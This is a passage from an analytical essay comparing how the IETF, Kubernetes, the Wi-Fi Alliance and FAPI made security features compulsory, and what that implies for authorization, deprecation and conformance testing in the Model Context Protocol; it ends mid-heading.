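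At the next meeting, in Vancouver that November, participants hummed against the options they could not live with. The HTTP Working Group's *HTTPbis Working Group Minutes* record strong hums against doing nothing and weaker ones against requiring a secure connection for HTTP/2, at least in web browsing. It seems that more people could accept mandatory encryption than inaction, but there were still too many objectors to ignore. Roy Fielding, one of HTTP's original designers, argued that HTTP servers run in too many kinds of places for a blanket rule. Developers from Chrome and Firefox had no interest in unencrypted HTTP/2, while Microsoft's representative wanted it.

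Nottingham (2013) tried to settle the matter a week later by proposing that HTTP/2 run only over https on the open web. Nottingham argued that the group could start with this strict rule and add a weaker form of encryption later if adoption was disappointing, but might not be able to start with the weaker form and tighten it later. Nottingham also pointed out that the proposal needed no change to the specification, which did not require browsers to support HTTP/2 without encryption.

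A reply on the IETF's general mailing list, *Mandatory encryption as part of HTTP2* (2013), objected that expiring certificates are fragile, that encryption drains phone batteries and burdens data centers, and that it prevents caching and makes debugging harder. Daniel Stenberg's *TLS in HTTP/2* (2015), a participant's account, ranks wanting to inspect traffic as the opponents' most important argument, ahead of the burden on small devices. Schools, prisons and antivirus companies had reasons to inspect traffic, and some people thought airplane and satellite links could not provide a decent network without intercepting and caching pages.

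Nottingham's own case against writing the rule into the standard was partly political. Proxy vendors and corporate network managers had built their businesses and routines around readable traffic. Rough consensus works well for technical questions but is little help in deciding whether to shut such people out. If the IETF tried, they could stay on HTTP/1.1 or develop a competing protocol. Nottingham preferred that browser makers demand encryption independently and that the standard leave room for the parties to contest the issue.

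The working group made its final decision in Zurich in January 2014, leaving unencrypted HTTP/2 in the specification. Its *HTTPbis Working Group Interim Meeting Minutes* (2014) show one participant proposing that HTTP/2 run only over TLS, and Chrome's Will Chan saying he would agree if the idea had any chance of succeeding. Peon thought the specification's wording hardly mattered because clients would do what they liked, but Chan replied that it might influence them.

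According to Stenberg, TLS had not been mandatory before, so the discussion started from that position and never left it. The published standard is therefore weaker than Schiller's rule, which would at least have put the encryption in every product. It still requires implementers who choose TLS to use version 1.2 or later, disable compression, and meet minimum key sizes. MCP's authorization rules are conditional in the same way.

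Browser makers then required the encryption that the standard had left optional. By March 2015, according to Stenberg, no released browser supported HTTP/2 without encryption. Entrust's *Raising the Benefits of HTTP/2 Security* (2015) reports that Apple announced the same policy for its operating systems that summer. Microsoft had planned to support unencrypted HTTP/2, according to a reminder that Nottingham (2014) answered in October 2014, but Microsoft's *HTTP/2 replaces SPDY/3* describes an Edge browser that falls back to HTTP/1.1 when a connection is not secure. Microsoft's *HTTP/2 on IIS* describes the same policy for its web server.

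A site that wanted the faster protocol for its visitors now had to encrypt, even though the specification did not require it. Each of the main browsers had become a dominant client, an application with so many users that anyone who wants to connect to it must follow its rules. One commenter on Stenberg's post wanted the IETF to stop browser makers from forcing TLS on everyone, and in 2016 the working group received another complaint about the "de facto requirement". Nottingham (2016) replied that the group had decided not to require TLS, and that browser policy was not relevant to its current work.

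Browsers had no such influence over other software. An unencrypted connection could start as HTTP/1.1 and upgrade to HTTP/2, but Benfield (2021) reported that few client implementations had ever deployed this upgrade. More often, both ends knew in advance that they would use HTTP/2. The revised specification, IETF's *HTTP/2* (2022), deprecated the upgrade but still allowed connections to start directly in HTTP/2. Engels (2025), in *Http2, HttpClient, and RFC 9113*, complained that Java's standard HTTP client supported only the deprecated upgrade. So unencrypted HTTP/2 is still in use, mostly where people browsing the web don't see it.

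The IETF eventually published, as an experiment, the weaker form of encryption that Nottingham had held in reserve. *Opportunistic HTTP/2 Security* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2017) describes a way to encrypt ordinary http traffic as a defense against passive monitoring, without showing users a lock icon.

### Static RSA in TLS 1.3

The next dispute was about TLS itself. Older versions allowed a method called static RSA, in which the browser chose a secret, encrypted it with the server's long-term public key, and sent it to the server. Both sides then derived the connection's keys from that secret. Anyone who holds the server's private key can decrypt every connection made this way, including those recorded years ago.

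Static RSA was convenient for banks, which gave copies of their private keys to monitoring equipment that decrypted traffic inside their data centers to detect fraud and find faults. But a thief or an intelligence agency that stole a key could also decrypt all the traffic it had recorded. The alternative, ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, has both sides create fresh keys for each connection and then discard them, so a key stolen later can't decrypt old traffic, a property called forward secrecy.

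The TLS working group removed static RSA from its draft of version 1.3 in 2014. Opinion among protocol engineers was already moving that way. At the Zurich meeting that January, a hum on requiring ephemeral keys in HTTP/2 had shown fairly strong support and no opposition, though many who would have objected were probably not in the room.

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology division of a US financial trade association, asked the TLS group to keep static RSA because regulated firms relied on it to monitor their own networks. Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer, refused on the group's mailing list, saying that the group was trying to build a more secure internet and that the request came very late in the process. Other participants told the firms to keep the older TLS 1.2 on their internal networks or to collect keys directly from the servers. These options were workable for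 some firms but expensive for a company with thousands of servers and monitoring tools built around a shared key.

Supporters of inspection then tried two compromises. A 2017 draft by Matthew Green and colleagues described how a data center could reuse one Diffie-Hellman key and share it with its monitoring equipment. A later draft by Russ Housley and Ralph Droms would have allowed inspection only if the client agreed. Critics feared that governments or network owners would pressure clients into agreeing, and in March 2018 the group found no consensus to take on the work. The final standard, RFC 8446, appeared that August without static RSA.

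By then the work had moved to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. In late 2018 ETSI published a variant called eTLS, which it renamed Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected to the TLS name. The server keeps the same Diffie-Hellman key for a long time instead of creating a fresh one, and gives a copy to the monitoring equipment. The equipment can then decrypt the traffic by combining that key with what the client sends in the clear. An ordinary TLS 1.3 client can connect to such a server without modification.

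This is simple forum shopping by people who had already lost elsewhere. The IETF could protect the name, but it couldn't stop another body from publishing the technique or a company from using it. It is hard to tell how many companies use the variant, because it would mostly be used inside private networks. On the public web, browsers and large sites adopted TLS 1.3 without waiting for the banks.

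### Encryption in QUIC

QUIC carries web traffic in place of TCP, the older protocol that splits data into packets and resends lost ones. Google began developing QUIC in 2012 and tested it between Chrome and its own services. The IETF took over the design in 2016 and published the first standard version, RFC 9000, in May 2021. QUIC sets up encryption with TLS 1.3 as it opens a connection, and the standard has no mode for sending application data unencrypted.

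Encryption also hides much of the information that TCP leaves exposed, such as which packets have arrived. Network operators had long used that information to measure delays and locate faults, and they wanted some of it back. After a long argument, the group gave them a single bit that changes value once per round trip, so that an observer can estimate the delay. Each end decides whether to use the bit, and implementations must let administrators turn it off. Even where it is on, implementations must leave it unused on at least one in sixteen network paths or connections, so that a user who disables it doesn't stand out. This reverses the Danvers arrangement, since protection is compulsory and only monitoring is optional.

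Data center operators complained instead that encrypting traffic between two machines in the same building uses processing power for little apparent benefit. Nick Banks of Microsoft drafted an extension that would let both ends of a connection agree to stop encrypting ordinary data. It never became an IETF standard, though two companies that control both ends could build something similar privately.

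QUIC's designers had an advantage over the IPv6 group because encryption served the implementers' own interests. It kept network equipment from reading QUIC's fields and coming to depend on them, which would have made later changes harder. QUIC also opened connections faster than the usual combination of TCP and TLS. A network can still block QUIC, and browsers then generally fall back to TCP, but for an https site the fallback is encrypted too, so the operator gains very little readable traffic.

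### Why some requirements held

| Dispute | Final wording | Who bore the cost | Rival forum or fallback | What companies deployed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec in IPv6 | MUST until 2011, then SHOULD | Device makers | No rival forum, but TLS and SSH met many of the same needs | Some devices lacked it even under the MUST; later said to be common | Latest draft keeps SHOULD |
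| Encryption in HTTP/2 | Optional, with strict rules for those who use TLS | Site operators, proxy vendors and network managers | HTTP/1.1 | Encrypted only in the main browsers; some unencrypted use elsewhere | Unencrypted use still allowed; upgrade from HTTP/1.1 deprecated |
| Static RSA in TLS 1.3 | Removed | Firms that inspected their own traffic | ETSI; also TLS 1.2 | Forward secrecy on the public web; unknown use of ETSI's variant | Removal stands |
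| Encryption in QUIC | No unencrypted mode | Network operators; some processing cost for servers | TCP | Encrypted connections between browsers and large services | Compulsory |

The clearest difference is in who bore the burden, as the earlier model of adoption would predict. The work of implementing IPsec fell to device makers, many of whose customers had no use for it. Browser makers and operators of large websites wrote much of the software for TLS 1.3 and QUIC and wanted the protection themselves, while banks and network operators lost their view of the traffic. A bank could keep using TLS 1.2 inside its own data center, but it couldn't stop Chrome from adopting 1.3.

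The disputes over TLS 1.3 and QUIC are less encouraging for agent protocols than they may look, because the implementers got what they wanted and the disadvantages to others had little effect on the outcome. Audit logs are closer to IPsec, because the server author would do the work largely for other people's benefit.

Adoption also depended on what happened to a product that left the feature out. Two IPv6 devices can exchange packets without IPsec, so a vendor who ignored the MUST might never get a complaint. A QUIC implementation without encryption can't complete a connection with a standard one, so its developer finds out at the first test. Browser makers created the same pressure to encrypt in HTTP/2, though the specification didn't require it.

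The starting draft helped the winning side in three of the disputes. The opponents of compulsory TLS in HTTP/2, the people who kept static RSA out of TLS 1.3 and those who kept encryption in QUIC were all defending the existing position. IPsec is the exception. The MUST was already in place, but its defenders still lost, perhaps because too many vendors had ignored it for them to claim that it was working.

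Four disputes can't show which of these explanations matters most, because the explanations overlap. QUIC, for example, had willing implementers, a built-in refusal to connect and a favorable starting draft. The disputes also can't show a success rate, because they are famous for having been fought over. In many other IETF protocols, a security requirement passed without a quarrel, or vendors ignored it and nobody wrote about it.

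The ETSI variant is the closest parallel to a mandatory audit log. Forward secrecy depends on the server deleting its keys, and a client that sees only one connection can't tell whether it has. The IETF could remove static RSA from the messages the two sides exchange, but it had no such way to make a server delete its keys. A mandatory log would be similarly hard to enforce.

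## Changing defaults and removing unsafe options: the Kubernetes record

The IETF publishes documents, and a company that ignores one can still sell its product. Kubernetes, an open-source project that Google started, publishes software that companies use to run other programs across many machines, restart them when they fail and connect them to each other. If the project changes a default, everyone who upgrades gets the new behavior unless they have chosen their own setting. MCP's maintainers have some of the same power through their reference SDKs.

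### Who runs Kubernetes

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) holds the Kubernetes name and certifies vendors' versions of the software. Like the AAIF, it is an industry-funded body inside the Linux Foundation. Kubernetes contributors make the technical decisions and elect a Steering Committee. In 2021, a record 13 candidates ran for four seats, according to the newsletter Last Week In Kubernetes Development. In MCP, by contrast, the Lead Maintainers choose the Core Maintainers.

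Each special interest group (SIG) looks after one part of Kubernetes. SIG Auth handles access to the API server, the program that receives instructions for a cluster. A cluster is a set of machines that Kubernetes manages together. Anyone who wants to make a significant change writes a Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal (KEP), a design document much like MCP's SEPs. Vendors' staff hold influential positions in Kubernetes too. Eric Chiang, who co-led SIG Auth in 2017, also ran Kubernetes development at CoreOS, which sold a version of Kubernetes to large companies.

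New features usually go through alpha, beta and stable stages. Under the project's deprecation policy (Kubernetes), a feature's switch is off by default in alpha and on by default in beta. Once the feature is stable, the switch stops working, and the project later deletes it. A protection that follows this path can go from optional to on by default to mandatory to use without a dispute over making it a MUST requirement.

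Removing a feature takes longer. The project first deprecates it, which means warning users that it will be removed. Under the current policy, a stable setting for administrators must then keep working for at least six months or one release, whichever is longer. For a beta part of the programming interface, the minimum is nine months or three releases. Stable parts of that interface stay for as long as version 1 of Kubernetes lasts, and the project has no plans for a version 2 that would remove any. Contributors enforce these rules on each other. Last Week In Kubernetes Development reported that the project had restored some unused command-line options because their removal hadn't followed the process.

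### Role-based access control

Early Kubernetes clusters could use attribute-based access control (ABAC) to decide who was allowed to do what. ABAC kept its rules in a file on the API server's machine. To change a rule, an administrator had to log in to that machine with full privileges, edit the file and restart the API server.

Role-based access control (RBAC) lets administrators change permissions through Kubernetes itself. A role is a list of permitted actions, such as viewing programs but not deleting them, and a binding gives that role to a person or a program. The binding can apply to the whole cluster or to a single namespace, a named section of it. In Chiang's (2017) example, a team can see what is running in the "dev" namespace but gets an error when it looks in "prod". Users start with no permissions and each role only adds some, so roles work much like MCP's authorization scopes.

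Some clusters already used an early form of RBAC in version 1.5. It reached beta in version 1.6, in March 2017, and became stable in 1.8 later that year. In December, about nine months after the beta, Kubernetes SIG-Auth (2017) reported in slides that almost all installation tools turned it on by default.

Switching from ABAC to RBAC could break any application that sent requests to the API server. Kubernetes gives each program in a cluster a token to use with the API server, and under the loose ABAC rules then common, that token gave broad access. In an example from Kubernetes (2017), a plain web server could use its token to list other programs in the cluster. With only RBAC running, the same request failed. Administrators could ease the move by running both systems at once, but the API server then accepted any request that either system allowed, so the looser rules still applied until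 someone turned ABAC off.

Operators accepted this disruption because they wanted RBAC. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had been "eagerly awaiting" it, according to its *Implement authentication/authorization in Kubernetes clusters*. Apprenda's *Enable RBAC support in Kubernetes*, a design note for an installation tool, lists large enterprises' preference for RBAC as one reason to enable it. In the adoption model, the private benefit s was high for the companies that had to do the work. RBAC therefore shows that an open project can change a default quickly, but not that it can do so against its implementers' wishes.

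The API server's own default never changed. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver* documentation for version 1.35, a server started without authorization settings still allows every request. The default did change in the tools that most people use to set up a cluster, including kubeadm, the project's own installer. Someone who builds a cluster by hand still has to configure authorization. ABAC is also still available, more than eight years after the project said to consider it deprecated.

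MCP could work the same way. Its specification could leave authorization optional while the SDKs and hosting platforms turned it on for every new remote server. This would protect most beginners and avoid a fight over the specification's wording, though it wouldn't protect developers who write servers from scratch.

### The unauthenticated port

The Kubernetes API server used to have two ports, or numbered entry points for network traffic. The secure port encrypted connections and checked who was making each request and whether they were allowed to. The other, port 8080 by default, did neither, so RBAC's rules did not apply to requests sent through it. According to old Kubernetes documentation, it was for testing, setting up a cluster, and other control programs on the same machine.

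By default, only programs on that machine could reach port 8080, but an administrator could open it to the whole network by changing one setting. Even the default was risky. A US Defense Department security guide, *CNTR R2 000120*, warns that anyone who gets onto the machine can use the port to take full control of the cluster.

The project deprecated the insecure port, 8080, in version 1.10, in March 2018. A comment in the source code (Kubernetes (2017)) reads, "No one should be using these anymore," referring to the settings that controlled the port. According to another comment, the maintainers had run into security concerns about how to do health checks without it. Monitoring software has to check regularly whether the API server is working, and port 8080 answered without credentials. To make the same check through the secure port, an operator has to give the monitoring software credentials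 or allow some anonymous requests. Kubespray's *[kubernetes] drop support for configuring insecure apiserver* shows that the installer had relied on the insecure port for some health checks.

The maintainers closed the port in two steps. In version 1.20, released on 8 December 2020 (Kubernetes, 2020), the API server stopped using it. Administrators could still set the port in their configuration, but only to 0, which meant off. Version 1.24, released on 3 May 2022 (Kubernetes, 2022), removed the setting. The port stayed available for about two years and eight months after the first warning, and the full cleanup took just over four years. *Kubernetes Version 1.24* (Kaushansky, 2022) told administrators to update any configuration that still used the old settings. This included people who had set the port to 0 to follow security advice.

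*K8s Upgrade Master 1.20* (2021), a hobbyist's account, describes upgrading a home cluster from version 1.18 to 1.20, after which the API server would not start. The cluster had only one API server, so the entire cluster stopped. The owner got it working again over the secure port, but used an ABAC policy that let anyone do anything, even without logging in. The owner called this "Highly insecure, but really convenient."

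This was a home cluster with little to protect, and we can't tell from one case how often administrators did the same. But it shows the limits of removing one unsafe option while leaving another in place. The upgrade required encrypted connections, although the cluster's machines didn't verify the server's certificate. The owner could still choose unsafe permissions.

Kubernetes' removal of the insecure port is the best example so far of an open project imposing a security requirement on everyone who upgrades, including those who found the port convenient. The removal succeeded partly because few people could defend a port that bypassed every permission check. The objections were practical, and better health checks could resolve them.

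### PodSecurityPolicy

Closing the port still left a gap in RBAC. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, and a pod can be anything from a web server to a command prompt with full control of the machine it runs on. RBAC can restrict who may create pods, but not the settings inside them. *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* (Sable, 2021) summarizes the problem as "a Pod is a Pod is a Pod." A developer with ordinary permission to start programs could therefore take over a machine. MCP's "files:write" scope can be too broad in a similar way.

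Red Hat's OpenShift, a commercial product built on Kubernetes, had a control for this before Kubernetes reached version 1.0 in July 2015. Contributors spent nine months discussing a simpler version for Kubernetes itself. According to Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022), they merged the basic design in February 2016 and the first code to enforce it in May, about two months before version 1.3. An administrator wrote policies that listed the permitted settings and used RBAC to set which policies applied to whom. If a pod didn't satisfy an applicable policy, Kubernetes did not run it.

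PodSecurityPolicy (PSP) failed closed, meaning that with no policy in place it rejected every pod. This is usually considered good security design, but it meant that before adding PSP to a working cluster, an administrator had to write policies for everything that ran there. PSP had no trial mode to show which pods it would reject, so administrators could find out only by risking an outage. Sable concluded that PSP could never be on by default.

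Because administrators had to opt in, PSP got too little testing, and other Kubernetes features often broke it. Software projects commonly included RBAC roles with their products but did not routinely include PSP policies, so administrators had to write more themselves. The permission rules were also confusing. A policy applied if either the pod's creator or the pod's own account had access to it, so administrators could easily allow more than they intended.

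The project deprecated PSP in version 1.21 (April 2021) and removed it sixteen months later in version 1.25 (August 2022), well after the nine-month minimum. PSP had never left beta, so the promise to keep stable parts of the interface did not cover it. The deprecation rules depend on a feature's maturity, not on whether it makes clusters safer. As a result, the project was able to remove PSP, and it still lets an API server start with every request allowed.

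The replacement, Pod Security Admission, is much simpler. Experience with PSP had shown that most users cared about only two or three policies, so the project defined three. Privileged allows everything, Baseline blocks the most dangerous settings but allows a pod with default settings, and Restricted follows current security advice. An administrator chooses a policy by adding a label to a namespace. Depending on the label, Kubernetes can refuse pods that break the policy or only warn about them. Administrators can therefore test a policy before enforcing it, which PSP did not allow.

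Pod Security Admission has been stable since Kubernetes 1.25 and is on by default, but the limits it can enforce on pods are optional. Unless an administrator labels a namespace or changes the default for the whole cluster, the policy is Privileged, which allows every pod.

The removal created work for anyone who had relied on PSP. Users of Google's hosted service had to turn PSP off before upgrading to 1.25 (Google Cloud's *PodSecurityPolicy deprecation*). Sable had warned people with elaborate policies that the replacement would be too limited for them, and pointed them to other tools such as Kyverno and Gatekeeper. Some projects were slow to remove their leftover PSP code. Liu deleted an OpenStack project's PSP template in June 2023, ten months after Kubernetes removed the feature (*Remove PodSecurityPolicy*).

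The worst failure would have been hard to notice. If an administrator had turned off PSP to upgrade and put nothing in its place, every program would have run normally, but no policy would have limited what new pods could do.

### A safety feature dropped, or a bad one replaced

PSP's removal can look like a clear case of an open project giving up safety for convenience. A cluster with PSP enabled ran no pods until someone added a policy, whereas Pod Security Admission allows any pod if no labels are set. Administrators who had taken the trouble to use the stricter tool lost the most, because the project removed detailed controls that some of them were using and directed them to separate software they would have to install and maintain.

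The maintainers could reply that PSP was strict only where someone had turned it on. If an administrator never touched the security settings, every pod could run, as is still the case. The difference matters for administrators who are willing to do some work. Under PSP, they had to understand Linux security settings, write policies for every program and risk stopping the cluster. Now they can add a label that produces warnings, fix the problems those warnings reveal and then start refusing unsafe pods.

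The second reading is a more convincing account of the design. PSP was too hard to add to existing clusters, partly because of its strict behavior. But the replacement makes clusters safer overall only if enough administrators use the labels to make up for the detailed policies that others lost. We can't tell whether they do from the default settings or from the number of clusters running version 1.25 or later.

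As a third option, the maintainers could have made Baseline the default for new namespaces. Ordinary pods would have passed, and an administrator could have made exceptions for the few that need deep access to a machine, such as networking software. Sable wrote in 2021 that the replacement could "eventually be active by default". It is now active by default, but at a level that blocks nothing. So far, the project has made the protection easy to use, but people still have to opt in to it.

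An MCP client that suddenly refused every unsigned tool would repeat PSP's mistake, and users would switch the check off. Warning about unsigned tools first would give server authors time to sign them, but the warnings would achieve little if no client ever started refusing those tools.

### MCP's twelve-month window

Before July 2026, MCP had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). The twelve-month minimum before removal is part of a new policy that classes each feature as Active, Deprecated or Removed. A public registry tracks the deprecated features. Jaiswal's guide to the release candidate lists five features for deprecation, including the protocol's own logging messages. None of them can be removed before 28 July 2027.

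One of the five is Sampling, which lets a server ask the client's language model to do work for it. Jaiswal explains that this complicated the trust boundaries between client and server and made server security harder to reason about. Developers whose products depend on Sampling now have at least a year to replace it, which helps small teams that can't rewrite their servers right away. But during that time, a feature the maintainers consider troublesome remains a legitimate part of the protocol, and new products can still adopt it.

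The wait could be much longer than a year. Kubernetes' current minimum for a stable administrator setting is only six months, yet the insecure port stayed usable for more than two and a half years after its deprecation. In both projects, the minimum sets only the earliest removal date, and someone still has to do the work. Kubernetes puts more pressure on its contributors by giving each beta part of the interface an expiry date, after which the API server stops offering it. Removing a deprecated feature from MCP takes a separate SEP, according to Model Context Protocol. If nobody writes one, or the Core Maintainers reject it, the feature stays.

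Removing an option from a specification also has less effect than removing it from a program. An administrator who upgraded to Kubernetes 1.20 could not reopen the insecure port, but an MCP server author can stay on an old version of the protocol for as long as enough clients still support it. Kubernetes users can put off upgrading too, but the project eventually stops supporting old releases. Sable announced PSP's deprecation nearly two years before the last release that included it was due to lose support.

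It is also unclear how the policy would apply to a missing protection. The maintainers can put Sampling in a registry and set a date because it is a named feature. Running a remote server without authorization is not a named feature, since authorization was always optional. To end the practice, the maintainers would have to write a new requirement and decide for themselves how much notice to give.

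MCP can tighten a requirement in stages. The new check on login servers relies on a value that the server sends. Clients can still accept servers that don't send it, but in a future version they will be expected to reject responses that leave it out. Kubernetes closed its insecure port in a similar way, with a warning first and a refusal later.

The same release turned an earlier recommendation into a requirement. A server may now ask the user for input only while it is handling a request from the client, to prevent unexpected prompts. The requirement was again bundled with changes that already forced implementers to rewrite how their products connect.

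That opportunity may not come again soon. The maintainers have said they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm, and that implementers who adopt the July 2026 version should be able to move to later versions without rewriting the same code. They also want new capabilities to start as optional extensions, which may never become part of the main specification. A proposal for mandatory scopes or signed tools would therefore probably have to start as an extension, and only developers who already wanted the protection would have a reason to adopt it.

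## Conformance tests and certification marks

A certification mark may give developers a reason to implement a safety feature they don't otherwise want. A foundation can't stop anyone from running open-source code however they like, but it owns the project's name and can withhold it from products that fail a conformance test. If enough buyers look for the name, vendors must pass the test to sell their products, even though the specification is voluntary. In the earlier model of adoption, a mark raises the private benefit s, because a vendor that leaves the feature out loses customers.

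### How a vendor earns the name

Certified Kubernetes is the CNCF's mark for Kubernetes products. Under the CNCF's terms, a vendor runs a test program that the CNCF supplies and sends in the results with a signed form. Once the CNCF accepts them, the vendor may use the logo and a name such as "XYZ Kubernetes". Certification is free for members and non-profits.

Vendors test their own products, so the terms don't let them stop customers from running the same tests. If a customer's results show that the product fails, the Linux Foundation can give the vendor 30 days to fix it and pass again. A vendor that doesn't must take the marks off its website and existing marketing within another 30 days.

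The right to the name also expires, either twelve months after the release of the Kubernetes version that the vendor tested or nine months after the next release, whichever is later. Vendors therefore have to keep passing newer tests to keep using the name.

Under CNCF's general rules, the Governing Board has to authorize each conformance program, because the foundation owns the marks. If the AAIF worked the same way, its paying members would decide whether MCP got a certification mark. The maintainers would still write the specification, and a conformance test can't easily require more than the specification does.

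### What Certified Kubernetes leaves out

Kubernetes limits its conformance tests to stable, non-optional features. The written rule gives examples of what it excludes, among them policy enforcement, the API server's logs, and anything that needs an admission plugin that is off by default. (An admission plugin can reject a request after the permission check, for instance because a program asks for too much control of the machine.)

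Role-based access control is outside the tests too. Riaan Kleinhans, who led the conformance work, described it in Kubernetes' *Spotlight on SIG Architecture* (2023) as optional, though most end users rely on it. A vendor can therefore earn the mark without showing that its product refuses unauthorized requests. The vendor also doesn't have to show that the API server records who requested what.

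The rule is sensible because the tests exist to ensure that a program written for one vendor's Kubernetes will run on another's, and they have to work for every provider. A missing log doesn't stop a program from running. Security controls can even interfere with the tests, and the conformance document discusses letting tests bypass measures such as PodSecurityPolicy, which a vendor might reasonably have turned on. But certification doesn't mean that a product is secure, and the CNCF's terms forbid vendors from suggesting that the foundation endorses their products.

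The terms also allow profiles, which are extra sets of tests with their own marks. Contributors had spent years discussing a profile that included access control, and it was still unfinished in October 2023. In *Conformance*, an open issue on the project's GitHub page, johnbelamaric makes a weaker request, that optional features behave the same way across the vendors that include them. This would catch a vendor whose access control was broken, but not one that had no access control.

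Kleinhans says that when discussions of the program began in 2018, tests covered only about 11% of the programming interface's endpoints, the separate operations that other software can call. The CNCF's board was willing to pay for the missing tests, but asked in return that contributors add no new feature without tests for its stable parts. The money helped coverage reach 100% in version 1.27, though that figure counts only eligible endpoints, so access control could stay untested without lowering it. Still, the board got a binding rule into a technical project whose specification it didn't control.

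### The AI program

On 27 October 2025, the CNCF's board voted by email to approve a second mark, for running AI software on Kubernetes (CNCF, 2025). The program opened two weeks later. A product must already be Certified Kubernetes to qualify. By March 2026 the number of certified platforms had nearly doubled, according to CNCF (2026), which also announced stricter requirements for version 1.35.

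Most of the requirements concern performance and compatibility, such as a standard way to assign graphics processors to programs. The main security requirement is that Kubernetes and the software that runs its containers must control access to those processors, so that one customer's program can't interfere with another's. This is useful on shared hardware, but it doesn't limit what an AI agent running on the cluster may delete.

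The program's method is more relevant to MCP than its content. Under the working group's rules, set out in a Kubernetes document, every requirement starts as a SHOULD and is eventually meant to become a MUST. This gives vendors notice and time to build the feature. Once the requirement is a MUST, it counts toward the mark, so a vendor that ignores it risks losing the mark.

The AI conformance mark rests on weaker evidence than the original mark. Vendors fill in a checklist and link to public documentation, which CNCF reviewers typically check within ten business days. k0s' *Kubernetes AI conformance* is a careful example that includes results from a two-machine cluster. Google's *Kubernetes goes AI-First* (April 2026) reported that the community was adding automated tests and planning stricter security requirements.

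### Marks that go beyond the standard

The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association, has used its certification mark to make security compulsory. In 2004 the IEEE, the engineering body behind the underlying radio standard, completed a stronger protection for wireless networks. The Alliance began certifying products for it that September under the name WPA2, but support was optional at first. From March 2006, every new device had to support WPA2 to carry the Wi-Fi CERTIFIED logo. The Alliance launched WPA2's successor, WPA3, in June 2018 and made it compulsory in July 2020.

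Manufacturers could sell uncertified routers, but the logo was worth having, and the Alliance generally relied on independent laboratories for the tests. It also helped that the feature became mandatory only after eighteen months to two years, because manufacturers who wanted it could find the problems before the others had to build it.

The Alliance's rule required certified devices to support WPA2 and WPA3, but it didn't require anyone to use them. A café can still run an open network on a certified router, and older devices don't gain WPA3 when the rule changes. Conformance tests also can't fix a weak design. In 2019, less than a year after WPA3 certification began, Mathy Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen published attacks on how WPA3 handles passwords.

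Financial-grade API (FAPI) applies the same idea to authorization. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, designed it for banking as a profile of OAuth, the framework that MCP's authorization rules also build on. OAuth leaves many choices to the implementer, and FAPI removes the ones its designers considered too risky. For example, FAPI 2.0, the current version, requires the server to tie each access token to a key held by the client, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it.

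Britain, Australia and Brazil built FAPI into their open-banking systems, which let customers share account data with other companies. Brazil also required participating banks to pass the OpenID Foundation's conformance tests, which include requests that a server must refuse. Banks run the tests on their own systems, as Kubernetes vendors do, and publish the results.

MCP could use a profile in the same way. OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) lists three ways for an MCP client to prove its identity to a login server: a shared secret, a signed token or a certificate. FAPI 2.0 forbids the shared secret. An MCP profile for servers that can change or delete data could do the same and make authorization compulsory. The core specification could stay as it is, so the developer of a weather server would have no reason to object. But someone would have to own the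 certification mark, and enough banks would have to insist on it. A voluntary MCP profile would also lack the regulatory backing that FAPI had in its most successful cases.

### Tests for the project itself

Foundations can also set conditions for their own projects. To reach "graduated", the highest of the CNCF's three maturity levels, a project needs an independent security audit with published results and must fix the critical problems the auditors find. It also needs a passing Best Practices badge from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation body. Maintainers earn the badge by answering a public questionnaire about matters such as how people can report vulnerabilities and whether the project has automated tests.

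These conditions apply to the people who write the shared code but don't bind vendors who sell products based on it. An audit might find a way around Kubernetes' permission checks, but it wouldn't oblige a vendor to turn them on. A project can also join or advance too early to face the conditions. Kubernetes graduated, reaching the top level, in March 2018, more than a year before its first published audit, while later candidates had to be audited before they could graduate. MCP likewise joined the AAIF too early to face any entry requirements.

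### MCP's test suite

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a rule much like the one the CNCF's board asked of Kubernetes. SEP-2484, dated 27 March 2026 in MCP's index, applies to Standards Track proposals, which change the protocol itself. These proposals can't become final until the conformance suite includes a matching scenario. In a scenario, the test program acts as the client or the server and checks what the other side does.

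SEP-2484 (Model Context Protocol) also requires a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD in a proposal, each with either a test or a reason for not testing it. A product that ignores a SHOULD gets a warning instead of a failure. The rule isn't retroactive, and it exempts advice on hardening a product's internals. Above all, it covers only behavior that the other side can observe, such as messages, error codes or a closed connection. If none of a proposal's requirements are observable, the proposal needs no test scenario.

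The bank's audit log would probably fall into that gap. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, a June 2026 report by the developers of an independent SDK, reproduces the suite's list of exclusions. The list includes a recommendation that clients log a warning when they reject certain faulty tools, which is excluded on the grounds that log output is not "wire-observable". The same reason would apply to a mandatory requirement (a MUST).

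Another excluded requirement is tested indirectly. When a server needs more input from the user, it can give the client a block of data to return later, and it MUST protect that data against tampering. The suite can't inspect how the server does this, but a separate scenario sends back altered data and checks that the server rejects it. A logging rule could similarly require the server to return a signed receipt for each deletion, which the suite could check. The receipt wouldn't prove that the server kept the log entry for long, but it would give the client evidence to use in a dispute.

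Authorization is easier to observe, and the suite tests much of it, though almost entirely on the client side. The table covers some of the main rules, based on the June 2026 suite.

| Authorization rule | Who has to follow it | Did the suite test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check which login server sent the reply | Client | Yes, with six checks |
| Never send one login server's credentials to another | Client | Yes |
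| Keep refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens, confidential | Client | No; the suite can't see how a client stores them |
| Identify itself in its replies | Login server | No; the suite didn't run a full login |
| Refuse a request that has no valid token | MCP server | No |
| Accept only tokens issued for this server | MCP server | No |

The suite tests servers, but it had no scenarios that checked whether they enforce authorization. In the deletion example, it could check whether the assistant obtained its token properly, but not whether the company's file server would refuse to delete three files without a token.

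pcarleton (2026) proposed tests for this in January. The test program would supply a stand-in login server and check that the MCP server turns away a request without a token, points the client to the right place to log in, and then accepts an authorized request. The listed checks don't include a token issued for another service, or one with too narrow a scope. Even with the addition, a server that accepted "files:read" for a deletion might pass. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* still listed an authorization suite only for clients that June.

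### Who has to take the tests

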